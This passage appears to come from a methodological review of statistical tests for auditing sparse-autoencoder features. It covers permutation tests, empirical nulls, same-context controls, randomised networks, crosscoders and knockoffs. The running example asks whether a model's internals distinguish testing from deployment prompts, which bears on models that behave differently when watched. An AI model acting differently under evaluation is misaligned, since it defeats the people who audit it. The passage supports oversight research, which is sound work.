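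Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied the maximum statistic to SAE features, although not to a contrast between testing and deployment. They compared Qwen3-1.7B's feature activations on answers to introspective questions with those on answers to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup. The largest real difference in mean activation was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so the adjusted p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

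Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled single completions, although the data came from 20 prompts of each kind with up to 100 completions per prompt. This makes the shuffled differences too small. In the extreme case where all completions of a prompt gave identical activations, the differences should have been nine or ten times larger, and the 95% range of the shuffled maxima would have ended at about 32, slightly above the real value, instead of 3.34. Completions do vary, so the result may well hold, but a test that shuffled whole prompts would have been more convincing.

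The study also shows that the choice of statistic matters. The researchers ranked features by a z-score, which divides each feature's difference by the spread of differences across all features. They could not use this score for the permutation test because it looked larger with shuffled labels than with real ones. Shuffling shrinks both the largest difference and the spread across features, so their ratio does not necessarily fall.

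Raw differences avoid this problem, but features with large activations then determine the significance threshold for all the others. An auditor can make features comparable by dividing each feature's difference by its standard error, calculated across prompts and recomputed after every shuffle.

### What happens if the standard error is too small?

Auditors can also calculate p-values without shuffling. They divide the gap by its standard error, which estimates how much the gap varies by chance, and look up the result on the normal curve. This is fast and has no lower limit on p-values, but it relies on the standard error being right.

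If the true spread of chance gaps is 1.2 times the assumed one, a test with a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 10% of the features that do not differ, twice as many as it should. The relative error is much larger at stricter thresholds. In the dictionary example, a threshold of 0.00027 would flag about 79 such features instead of about 9.

BH then adds to the error because it loosens the cut-off when more features pass, even when the additional ones are false. With normally distributed gaps, it would select about 240 features, and about two thirds of them would be false, although the auditor would still report an FDR of 10%.

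Errors of this size occur in practice. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied linear probes, classifiers that here predict a demographic group from a weighted sum of activations. They scored each fifth of the data with a probe trained on the other four fifths (five-fold cross-validation), and repeated this with five random divisions of the data. To calibrate the test, they ran the whole procedure on pure noise, mostly 1,000 times per setting.

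The true spread of the scores was 1.17 to 1.31 times what the standard formula gives for independent observations. The formula does not account for the large overlap in training data between probes for different fifths. The table shows how often each version of the test, run at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, found a signal in the noise.

| Assumed spread of chance results | False positives |
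|---|---|
| Standard formula, treating the five divisions as independent samples | 22% to 32% |
| Standard formula | 7% to 11% |
| 1.4 times the standard formula | 2% to 4% |

The worst error was to treat five splits of the same data as five independent samples, even though each split contains the same sentences. In a test with deliberately duplicated data points, this approach had a false-positive rate of 37%, and even the version with the factor of 1.4 reached 12%. Near-identical prompts in an audit could raise the false-positive rate in a similar way.

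Hai and Li also found that, without calibration, a set of 24 tests had a 0.83 to 0.95 probability of containing at least one false positive. Using the calibrated test with a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 0.03 or less in the settings with 1,000 runs. The factor of 1.4 is specific to their procedure, so an auditor using a different one would have to measure the spread again, for instance with a same-context control.

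### Efron's empirical null

In 2004, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed another way to find the right spread. In a scan of thousands of features, most should not differ, so the auditor can estimate from the results how much gaps vary by chance. The auditor first converts each feature's gap into a z-value. If the feature does not differ and the assumptions are right, its z-value follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called the theoretical null. The auditor then fits a normal curve to the middle of the histogram of z-values, where real differences should be rare, and uses this "empirical null" instead.

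For example, half of all z-values should lie between −0.67 and 0.67. If half of them lie between −0.81 and 0.81, the spread is 1.2 times what it should be. Dividing every z-value by 1.2 before calculating the p-values would reduce the number of false features from 79 to about 9. The method can also correct a shift, in which the middle of the histogram is not at zero.

The method assumes that the great majority of features do not differ, which for Efron meant at least 90%. This is reasonable if 100 or even 1,100 of 32,768 features differ. It is doubtful if the two sets of prompts differ in topic, length and format, because a large share of the dictionary may respond to those differences. The real differences would then widen the middle of the histogram and be counted as chance variation in the empirical null.

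The histogram alone doesn't show whether a spread of 1.2 comes from a dependence between prompts that the auditor overlooked or from slight differences in thousands of features. A same-context control can help because it has the same dependence but no real differences. If its z-values have a spread of 1, the excess spread in the actual comparison probably comes from real differences.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

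Even a correct permutation test gives a misleading p-value if the auditor used the same data to choose what to test. If no feature differs between testing and deployment, the feature with the smallest p-value in a scan will still look just as convincing when the auditor retests it on the same prompts. On new prompts, it has only a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less.

The bias is larger when the auditor searches over combinations of features or directions in activation space. Hai and Li simulated two classes with no difference between them, using 300 examples with 768 dimensions each, and estimated the distance between the classes along the direction that separated them best. When they used the same data to find the direction and measure the distance, they got 3.24 standard deviations. By their formula, at that distance a random member of one class would outscore a random member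 of the other about 99% of the time. When they estimated the difference separately on two halves of the data and combined the results, the distance fell to 0.50.

If the choice follows a fixed rule, the auditor can repeat it inside every shuffle. The maximum statistic does this for the rule "take the feature with the largest gap", and Gröger and colleagues did it for "take the most similar pair of layers". The shuffles have to include every step that depends on the labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen first identified words that were common in answers to introspective questions and rare in other answers. They then compared the features of introspective answers that contained these words with those of practical answers that did not. Their shuffles did not repeat this selection, so part of the difference they found may come from how they selected the answers.

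A person's judgement is harder to repeat a thousand times. An auditor who settles on a hypothesis by reading the labels of the top features and looking at examples needs to test it on new prompts or use sample splitting, exploring one random half of the prompts and testing on the other. Prompts from the same template have to stay in the same half, or the test half will partly repeat the first. The auditor also cannot choose another hypothesis after seeing the results of the test half.

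Splitting makes real differences harder to detect because each step uses only half the prompts. Suppose the auditor in the dictionary example uses the first half of the prompts to pick the 100 features with the largest gaps. About 50 of them would be real differences, and BH at 10% on the second half would confirm about 44. BH applied to all the features and all the prompts would have found 80. Splitting is therefore a poor replacement for a correction when the auditor can list every test in advance, and is most useful for hypotheses that nobody could have specified before looking at the data.

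## How is the whole procedure tested on data with nothing to find?

An audit can produce false findings even if every p-value is valid, because testing is only one step. Training the SAE can produce features that reflect the SAE more than the model. The auditor may choose the layer where the contexts happen to look furthest apart, and a fluent label can make an arbitrary direction look like a concept.

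Auditors can check for these problems by running the whole procedure on a null, a case where they know there is nothing to find.

### Splitting one context in half

In a same-context control, the auditor takes prompts from one context, for example 400 deployment prompts. The auditor splits them at random into two groups of 200, labels one group "test" and runs the full audit on the two groups. No feature truly differs between them, so every finding is false.

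When nothing differs, the FDR equals the FWER. An auditor who uses BH at 10% should therefore report one or more features in at most 10% of random splits, or about 20 of 200. The count varies by chance, but if the true rate is 10%, it reaches 28 only about 4% of the time. A count that high is evidence of an error somewhere in the procedure.

This check is very sensitive to errors in the p-values. Suppose chance gaps are 1.2 times as wide as the auditor assumes. At a threshold of 0.05, this only doubles the false positives, but with 32,768 independent features, BH at 10% would report something in more than 99% of the 200 splits. A single split is far less informative, because a procedure that produces false findings half the time would still pass half the time.

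Counting how many features in each split fall below the cut-off from the real comparison also helps. With nothing to find, BH mostly operates near its strictest cut-off, about 0.000003, whereas the cut-off in the earlier example with 100 real differences was 0.00027. On average, about 9 features per split should fall below 0.00027. If the average is 30 instead, a real list with 80 true differences at that cut-off would also include about 30 false ones, making it about 27% false.

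The auditor has to split the prompts the same way the real contexts divide them. Splitting single prompts at random makes them exchangeable, so a permutation test that shuffles single prompts gives valid p-values in the control, whatever the prompts are. In the real comparison, whole templates may belong to one context, and the same test can then flag about 31% of the features that do not differ, as in the earlier example. The control reveals this error only if the auditor assigns whole templates to one half or the other.

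Each run must also repeat every choice that used the context labels. An SAE trained on general text can be reused unchanged, but an auditor who tried several SAEs and kept the one that best separated the contexts must repeat that selection for every split. To check the feature labels, the auditor can mix top-ranked features from control runs into the real list without telling the labeller, whether a person or a language model, which are which. If the control features receive alarming labels as often as the real ones, such labels are weak evidence in the real list too.

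No published audit that compares testing with deployment appears to have reported a control of this kind.

### Differences that a random split hides

A procedure that passes the same-context control rarely reports sampling noise as a difference, but the differences it finds may still have nothing to do with testing and deployment. If an audit compared chatbot conversations with school mathematics, a feature for equations would show a large gap because the subjects differ. Statisticians call this confounding. The control cannot detect it, because two random halves of the chatbot conversations have much the same mix of subjects and the feature would show no gap between them.

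Wording alone may cause such a gap. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, in which only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features can fire at once. They rewrote texts without changing the meaning and checked which features still fired. In a dictionary of 12,288 features for the small model GPT-2, common features still fired 95.6% of the time, but rare ones only 58.5%. Many rare features score just above the cut-off, so a slight change in wording lets other features displace them. If test prompts consistently use benchmark phrasing and deployment prompts do not, rare features could fire differently on the two sets even where the meaning is the same.

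An auditor can roughly gauge the size of the problem by comparing two sources from the same context, such as the two benchmarks that Heidari and colleagues used. If the benchmarks differ from each other on as many features as they do from the deployment data, differences between sources could explain the whole result. This comparison does not measure the false-positive rate, because features really do differ between the benchmarks.

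### Dead salmon and randomised networks

Another kind of null keeps the prompts and removes what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this approach with an example from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately did not correct for the thousands of locations they tested, and standard software found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

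The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT, an older language model, after setting all its weights to random values. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates their sentiment with the main directions of variation in each layer. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing. According to the paper, a Bonferroni or BH correction should remove them.

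A correction does not always solve the problem. A linear probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and even random weights turn different words into different activations. The probe therefore picks up a real difference between the texts that the network never learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that earlier studies obtained plausible explanations of random networks from feature attribution, SAEs, circuit discovery, causal abstraction and probes.

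The paper's remedy is a test with random networks as the baseline. The researcher resets the weights *B* times, applies the full method to each random network and counts the number *b* that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value then follows from the same formula as for a permutation test. The paper tries this with 100 random networks on three tasks:

| Probe | Compared with random guessing or a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
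|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech in BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Location of places in Pythia-160M | The model's input vectors already predict location | The final layers are significantly better |

For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the input vectors that represent each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

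In an audit, test and deployment prompts also use different words, so a random network would probably show gaps between them. If the trained model's gaps are no larger, the auditor has no evidence that training made the model distinguish the two contexts. Larger gaps would show that training matters, but they could arise because the model learned to recognise mathematics or layout. A layer that does no better than random networks may still contain the information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the token embeddings.

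Random networks can also be used to check feature labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. One version replaced all the weights with random values of the same mean and variance, another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training. A language model described what each sampled feature responds to, then used the description to judge whether tokens highlighted in new text activated it.

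In the largest model, these descriptions were about as accurate for the randomised networks as for the trained one. The gap was wider in smaller models. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the randomised ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the randomised networks mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. An auditor can check the top-ranked features for this pattern, because a feature that fires on a single word could exist without any training.

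### Dictionaries with random parts

The SAE can also be the source of the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

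No one knows the true directions in a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were partly random. In a "frozen decoder", the feature directions keep their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains. A "frozen encoder" fixes the weights that determine which inputs make each feature fire. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

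The partly random versions came close to ordinary SAEs on standard measures. The main scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a feature that matches a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing feature values.

The concept-matching test is the most relevant to an audit because it ranks features as an audit does, by the difference in mean activation between two sets of texts. In one setting, the best single feature classified texts with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing, whether the directions were trained or frozen at random. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

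This kind of chance differs from the kind BH controls. A random direction that happens to separate two kinds of text will probably also separate new texts of the same kinds. More prompts make its p-value smaller, and keeping it under BH is correct because its activation does differ between the contexts. But that difference doesn't show that the model has a concept corresponding to the direction.

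The evidence against trained SAEs is weaker than it looks from the headline scores. The soft-frozen version did best in the comparisons of reconstruction and editing, but it is not fully random, because at a cosine similarity of 0.8 about a third of a direction's squared length can come from training. Fully frozen directions did worse, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against about 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the standard measures, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

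An auditor could run the same context contrast with a frozen-decoder SAE. If it yields a similar number of features with equally convincing labels, the findings do not depend on the directions the ordinary SAE learned.

### Features that seem to belong to one model

The method itself can create differences in comparisons of two models. Researchers often make such comparisons with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that they train on both models at once. It receives both models' activations on the same text and produces one shared list of feature values. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list, using a separate direction for each model:

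$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here *f* is the value of feature *j* on text *x*, the two *d*'s are its directions, and the formulas leave out constant terms. If the base model's direction is near zero in length, the feature contributes only to the chat model. Researchers interpreted these "chat-only" features as concepts the model learned during chat training.

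Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this reading was often wrong. Their standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only features, but most of these failed a check for being specific to the chat model. They traced the errors to the training penalty, which adds, for each feature, its value times the combined length of its two directions.

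The penalty can shrink the base model's direction to zero when a feature matters less in that model, even if the base model still uses it. The penalty is also no lower when one feature represents a shared concept than when two do. Suppose a concept has directions of length 1 in both models. The penalty for one shared feature with value *f* is *f* × (1 + 1), and the total for two separate features, one for each model, is *f* × 1 + *f* × 1, which is the same. The crosscoder can therefore make a concept that both models have look like it belongs only to the chat model.

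To detect this, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of a feature's chat direction best fits the base model's activations and divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths, which largely removed the errors.

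The researchers then added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. With the new crosscoder, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

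In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed a crosscoder to detect small changes from fine-tuning. Such a method might find changes where there are none, so they ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each feature, they divided the length of its direction in one model by the combined length in both, which gives 0.5 for a fully shared feature. The features meant to capture differences all had values between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the researchers' checks by steering or by reading the texts that activated them most.

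This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass. Identical models have identical activations on the same text, whereas two versions of a model can differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. A harder null test would compare two models whose fine-tuning differed only in the random order of the data. A test on identical models also cannot detect the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues found, because it occurs only when a feature matters more in one model than in the other.

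Kassem and colleagues also claim a false-positive rate of 0% across ten fine-tuned models, but they count a false positive when a method fails to find any working feature for a model, which is normally called a miss. They examined the top three features for each model, and in most cases only the highest-ranked one affected the behaviour.

Both crosscoder studies compare two models, not two contexts, so their results do not show how often an audit that compares testing with deployment gives false findings. The same-context control is such an audit's closest equivalent to the identical-model test.

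### Random directions that all look alike

A null can also fail by making real effects impossible to detect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes an example from research on how models refuse requests. He asked whether particular directions in a model's activations lie within a "moral subspace", a space spanned by three directions he had derived from texts about morality. He measured how much of a direction falls within that space, on a scale from 0 to 1.

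For comparison, he drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they vary most where the activations do. A result counts as unusual if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results for these random directions. That percentile was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 for Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, a direction would therefore have to lie almost entirely within the moral subspace to count as unusual.

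A single entry in Qwen's list of activations accounted for 59% of the variance, compared with 32% for the largest entry in Llama and 1.4% in OLMo-3. Random directions that match Qwen's covariance nearly all point along that entry, so they resemble one another and score high on any subspace that includes part of that entry. An auditor who compares a feature's context gap with the gaps along such directions could have the same problem, because most of the random gaps would measure that one entry.

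Reblitz-Richardson mainly corrects for this by putting all entries on the same scale before drawing the directions. He checks the result with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activations effectively vary in. If the λ's are the variances along the main directions of variation, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Rescaling raised this number from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 for Llama, but it does not settle every case. In one comparison, the refusal direction scored 0.20 after rescaling, above the control directions at 0.10. When he removed the dominant entries instead, it scored 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. He concludes that when the two corrections disagree, the researcher has to measure at another token position or with a different prompt format.

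A same-context control would not expose a null result like the one on Qwen, because a test that almost never finds anything also gives few false alarms. The auditor needs a positive control, a case with a known effect that the test should detect. On OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured known moral directions at a token just before the model's reply. These directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score at that token was therefore not evidence that any other direction lay outside the moral subspace. This evidence comes from a single research programme, which established each kind of failure on only one or two of its four models.

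### What each null holds fixed

The nulls answer different questions because each one removes something different and leaves the rest of the audit in place.

| Null | What stays the same | What the auditor removes | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Model, SAE and prompts | The link between prompts and contexts | Confounding |
| Same-context control | Model, SAE and all steps of the audit | The difference between contexts | Confounding |
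| Randomised network | Architecture, prompts and labels | What the model learned | Learned responses to topic or format |
| Partly random SAE | Model, prompts and labels | Some of what the SAE learned | Confounding |
| Identical models | Text and comparison method | All differences between the models | Errors that arise only when models differ |
| Random directions | Covariance of the activations | The meaning of the direction | Low power when a few entries dominate |

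None of these nulls can show that a difference comes from the context and not from something else that varies with it.

Computing time also limits which nulls an auditor can use. Shuffles and same-context splits reuse saved activations, so hundreds of runs are practical. A randomised network requires new activations and, for a full repeat of the audit, a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE. At that rate, training SAEs for 100 randomised networks would take 50 days on one processor, and training them for the 20 needed to get a p-value below 0.05 would take 10 days.

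Those 20 networks would support only one test of the audit as a whole, such as whether the trained model has more significant features than the randomised networks. They could not provide a p-value for each feature, because a feature of the trained model has no fixed counterpart in a randomised network with its own SAE.

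## How can false discoveries be controlled when features are correlated?

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but SAE features overlap. If one feature fires more often on the test prompts by chance, other features that respond to similar text probably do too.

Some features are positively correlated because they are near-duplicates. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) compared work emails people wrote with and without ChatGPT and found three separate SAE features that picked up the same stock phrase, "I hope this email finds you well". Features can also be negatively correlated. A dictionary can split a broad concept such as mathematics into separate features for algebra and geometry, which may both be common in a benchmark but rarely fire on the same question.

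### What correlation does to a corrected list

Correlation can make individual lists less reliable even when the average share of false findings stays the same. In the earlier example of a dictionary with 100 real differences, BH at 10% listed 80 of them and about 9 false features. Suppose the features without a real difference come in sets of ten that always fire together, and the cut-off stays at 0.00027. The average number of false features is still about 9, but they now enter the list ten at a time. About 41 audits in 100 would list no false features, and about 22 in 100 would list at least 20, which is a fifth or more of the list.

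Duplicates also distort the count of findings, because BH controls the share of false features while most readers think in concepts. If the 80 real differences were ten copies each of eight concepts, and the 9 false features were unrelated to one another, the list would contain 17 concepts. More than half of those concepts would be false, even though only about 10% of the features are.

### When does BH still hold?

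In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH also controls the FDR under a certain kind of positive dependence. For any feature that does not differ between the contexts, a higher test statistic must never make high statistics for the other features less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if none of the correlations is negative.

A context contrast will often fail this condition. Features for algebra and geometry can be negatively correlated, and so can features in a TopK SAE, where one feature can displace another. Most auditors also use two-sided tests, which can fail the condition even when every correlation is positive.

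Failing the condition does not mean that BH gives too many false findings, only that this theorem no longer rules it out. Benjamini and Yekutieli also found a limit that holds under any dependence. With *m* tests, the FDR of BH at level *q* is at most

$$q \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

For 32,768 features the sum is about 11, so the limit on the false discovery rate for BH at 10% is about 110%, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 100%. The p-values would have to follow a very unusual pattern to come near the worst case. For example, whenever one fell just below the cut-off for a list of five, exactly four others would have to fall there too. There is no obvious reason for SAE features to behave like this.

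A same-context control gives some evidence of whether the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure controls false discoveries when features are correlated, because random halves of one context keep the real correlations between features. If BH passes the control, correlation is not inflating false discoveries when no features differ. The control cannot test the case where some features differ and others do not.

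### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

An auditor who wants a guarantee under any dependence can divide *q* by the sum and then run BH. Controlling the FDR at 10% across the whole dictionary means running BH at about 0.9%.

In the dictionary example, this correction lowers the cut-off from 0.00027 to about 0.000016. The auditor then finds about 57 of the 100 real differences, compared with 80 without the correction and 37 with Bonferroni at 5%. The expected number of false discoveries falls from 9 to about 0.5. If the dependence is harmless, the actual FDR is about 1%, well below the 10% the auditor asked for.

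The correction is a poor choice when few features differ. For a list of five features or fewer, its cut-off at 10% is stricter than Bonferroni's at 5%, even though Bonferroni gives a stronger guarantee and also holds under any dependence. The e-BH procedure, a version of BH that uses a different measure of evidence, avoids the factor of 11.

### How knockoffs work

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features but carries no information of its own about the outcome, which in an audit is the context label. If a real feature predicts the context label no better than its knockoff, the auditor has no reason to report it. Barber and Candès introduced the idea in 2015. The Model-X version, which Candès and colleagues published in 2018, requires the auditor to know how the features are distributed but not how they relate to the label.

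Valid knockoffs have two properties. First, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs does not change the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs. Second, given the real features, the knockoffs carry no further information about the label. The second property holds automatically if the auditor generates the knockoffs without looking at the labels.

For normally distributed features there is a formula. Let *X* be the table of feature values, one row per prompt, with each feature's mean subtracted, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. Then

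$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + U L^{\top}, \qquad L L^{\top} = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

where *U* is random noise from a standard normal distribution. *S* is a diagonal matrix that sets how far each knockoff departs from its original. A knockoff's covariance with every other feature is the same as the original's, but its covariance with the original itself is lower than the original's variance by the entry in *S*. Larger entries make the two easier to tell apart.

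The auditor then fits one model that predicts the context from all the features and all the knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each feature gets the statistic

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where the β's are the weights of the feature and its knockoff. A large positive *W* means that the real feature was much more useful. For a feature that satisfies the null hypothesis, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features at or below −*t*, written $n_-(t)$, therefore estimates how many false ones there are among the $n_+(t)$ features at or above *t*. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest threshold *t* for which

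$$\frac{1 + n_-(t)}{n_+(t)} \le q$$

and reports every feature with *W* at or above it. Here is an invented example with *q* = 10%:

| Threshold *t* | Features with *W* ≥ *t* | Features with *W* ≤ −*t* | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 1 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 3 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 9 | 16.7% |

If these were the only possible thresholds, the auditor would choose 0.2 and report 40 features. With valid knockoffs, this controls the FDR no matter how the features are correlated, and the auditor doesn't need to calculate p-values.

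In the first row, eight features scored clearly higher than their knockoffs and no knockoff scored higher than its feature by as much, yet the estimated share is 1/8 because of the 1 in the numerator. Any list of *R* features has an estimated share of at least 1/*R*, so knockoff+ cannot return fewer than 10 features at an FDR of 10%, or fewer than 20 at 5%. If only six features truly distinguish the contexts, the auditor will usually get an empty list, however strong the six are. BH and the maximum statistic can report a single feature.

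### Two duplicates can hide each other

Knockoffs test the null hypothesis that a feature adds no information about the context once all the other features are known. The earlier examples used BH on a list of gaps to test a different null hypothesis, that a feature does not differ between the contexts.

Suppose two features always fire together, on the words "choose the correct answer", in 60% of test prompts and 10% of deployment prompts. BH would report both because each differs strongly between the two sets. But once the value of one is known, the other adds no information, so the knockoff null hypothesis is true for each, and reporting neither counts as a correct result.

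Near-duplicate features can also keep *W* near zero across the whole dictionary. Enkhbayar's version gives every feature the same entry in *S*, which is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If two features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.99, that eigenvalue is at most 0.01, so the entry is at most 0.02. Every feature with variance 1 then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff, and the regression can hardly distinguish originals from knockoffs. Giving each feature its own entry confines the problem to the near-duplicates.

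The conditional null hypothesis can still help an auditor exclude differences caused by formatting. If a feature fires on test prompts only because they contain numbered options, it adds no information once the features for numbered options are known, so it should not be selected. But a feature that reflects the model's recognition of a test would also be excluded if it fired exactly when those options appeared. The result also depends on which features the auditor includes. If two features are duplicates, each is null given the other, but removing one beforehand can make the other a finding.

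Guo and colleagues used disentangled feature importance, which converts the correlated features into uncorrelated ones, measures how much each of those contributes to predicting an outcome, and then divides the credit among the original features. Two duplicates would share the credit instead of both losing it. Guo and colleagues turned the scores into tests and applied BH, so their guarantee still depends on how those tests are correlated.

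### Knockoffs on a real dictionary

Enkhbayar's study appears to be the first to apply Model-X knockoffs to SAE features. The outcome was the sentiment of film reviews rather than the context, and the data were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. Enkhbayar ran knockoff+ at an FDR of 10% on the 512 most active features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The resulting threshold of 0.158 selected 129 features. Under the knockoff+ rule, this means at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or below, so the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 9.3%.

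Knockoffs in general provide this guarantee without assuming normality, but the formula Enkhbayar used requires normally distributed features, contrary to the paper's claim that no such assumption is needed. SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero. The feature with the third-highest *W* fired on only 5.2% of the sentences. A knockoff from the formula contains continuous noise, so it is nonzero on practically every sentence and can be negative. This makes it easy to tell from the original, and swapping the two would change the joint distribution. Enkhbayar also estimated the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries, from the same 4,096 sentences.

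As a result, the true FDR could be above or below 10%, and Enkhbayar does not report checking it. A researcher could check it by keeping the real activations, picking 50 features, and generating artificial labels that depend only on those 50. The researcher would then know which features are null and could count how many of them the procedure selects over many repetitions.

Enkhbayar ran the procedure with a single random seed. Knockoffs contain random noise, so another seed would give different values of *W* and a different list of features. The strongest features would probably be selected again, but the paper does not report how many of the 129 would be.

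Enkhbayar presents the separation between selected and rejected features as further evidence. The mean *W* of the selected features was 5.4 times the mean absolute *W* of the rest. Part of that gap comes from the selection rule, which requires a *W* of at least 0.158. Even if all 512 values were normally distributed noise, picking the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is also weak support because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences.

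The paper also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry noise or spurious correlations, but a feature's failure to pass does not show this. The feature may duplicate another one, or have a real effect too weak to detect in this sample. The published values of *W* suggest that more features carry signal than the list contains. *W* was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. Null features should have positive values about as often as negative ones, so they can account for at most roughly 180 of the positive values. That leaves about 152 features with some signal of their own, compared with about 117 on the list if 12 of its 129 features are false discoveries.

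Null features get negative *W* values by chance, and the method relies on counting these values, so a negative value is not evidence that a feature is misleading. Enkhbayar nevertheless interprets the most negative features, with *W* as low as −0.445, as misleading patterns that a simple correlation would have wrongly selected.

An auditor with 400 prompts would find the method hard to use. Enkhbayar had eight sentences per feature. At that ratio, the auditor could test only 50 features, and at least 10 of them would have to pass. The covariance matrix does not involve the labels, so the auditor could estimate it from a much larger set of unlabelled prompts if they came from the same sources in the same proportions, but the regression would still have only 400 labelled prompts.

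### Allowing a few false findings

Carlson, an economist, uses SAE features to compare groups of texts, such as survey answers from people who received different information. The design is close to a context contrast, with the group in place of the context. Carlson avoids BH because it assumes independence or a known kind of dependence, and knockoffs because they require assumptions about how each feature is distributed. The method controls a looser version of the FWER instead:

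$$k\text{-FWER} = P(V \ge k)$$

As before, *V* is the number of false findings. With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary FWER. Carlson mostly uses *k* = 5 at a level of 5%, so the probability of five or more false findings is at most 5%.

For each text, the method records only whether each feature fired. It then compares how often each feature fired in the two groups and divides the difference by its standard error. The cut-off comes from a simulation called a multiplier bootstrap. For every text, the researcher calculates how far each feature departs from its average, multiplies all these departures by the same random number from a normal distribution, and then adds up the results for each feature across texts. This gives a set of differences due to chance alone. Using the same number for all of a text's features preserves their correlations, as shuffling the labels does in a permutation test.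 The researcher repeats this thousands of times and records the fifth-largest difference each time. The cut-off is the value that the fifth-largest difference exceeds in only 5% of repetitions.

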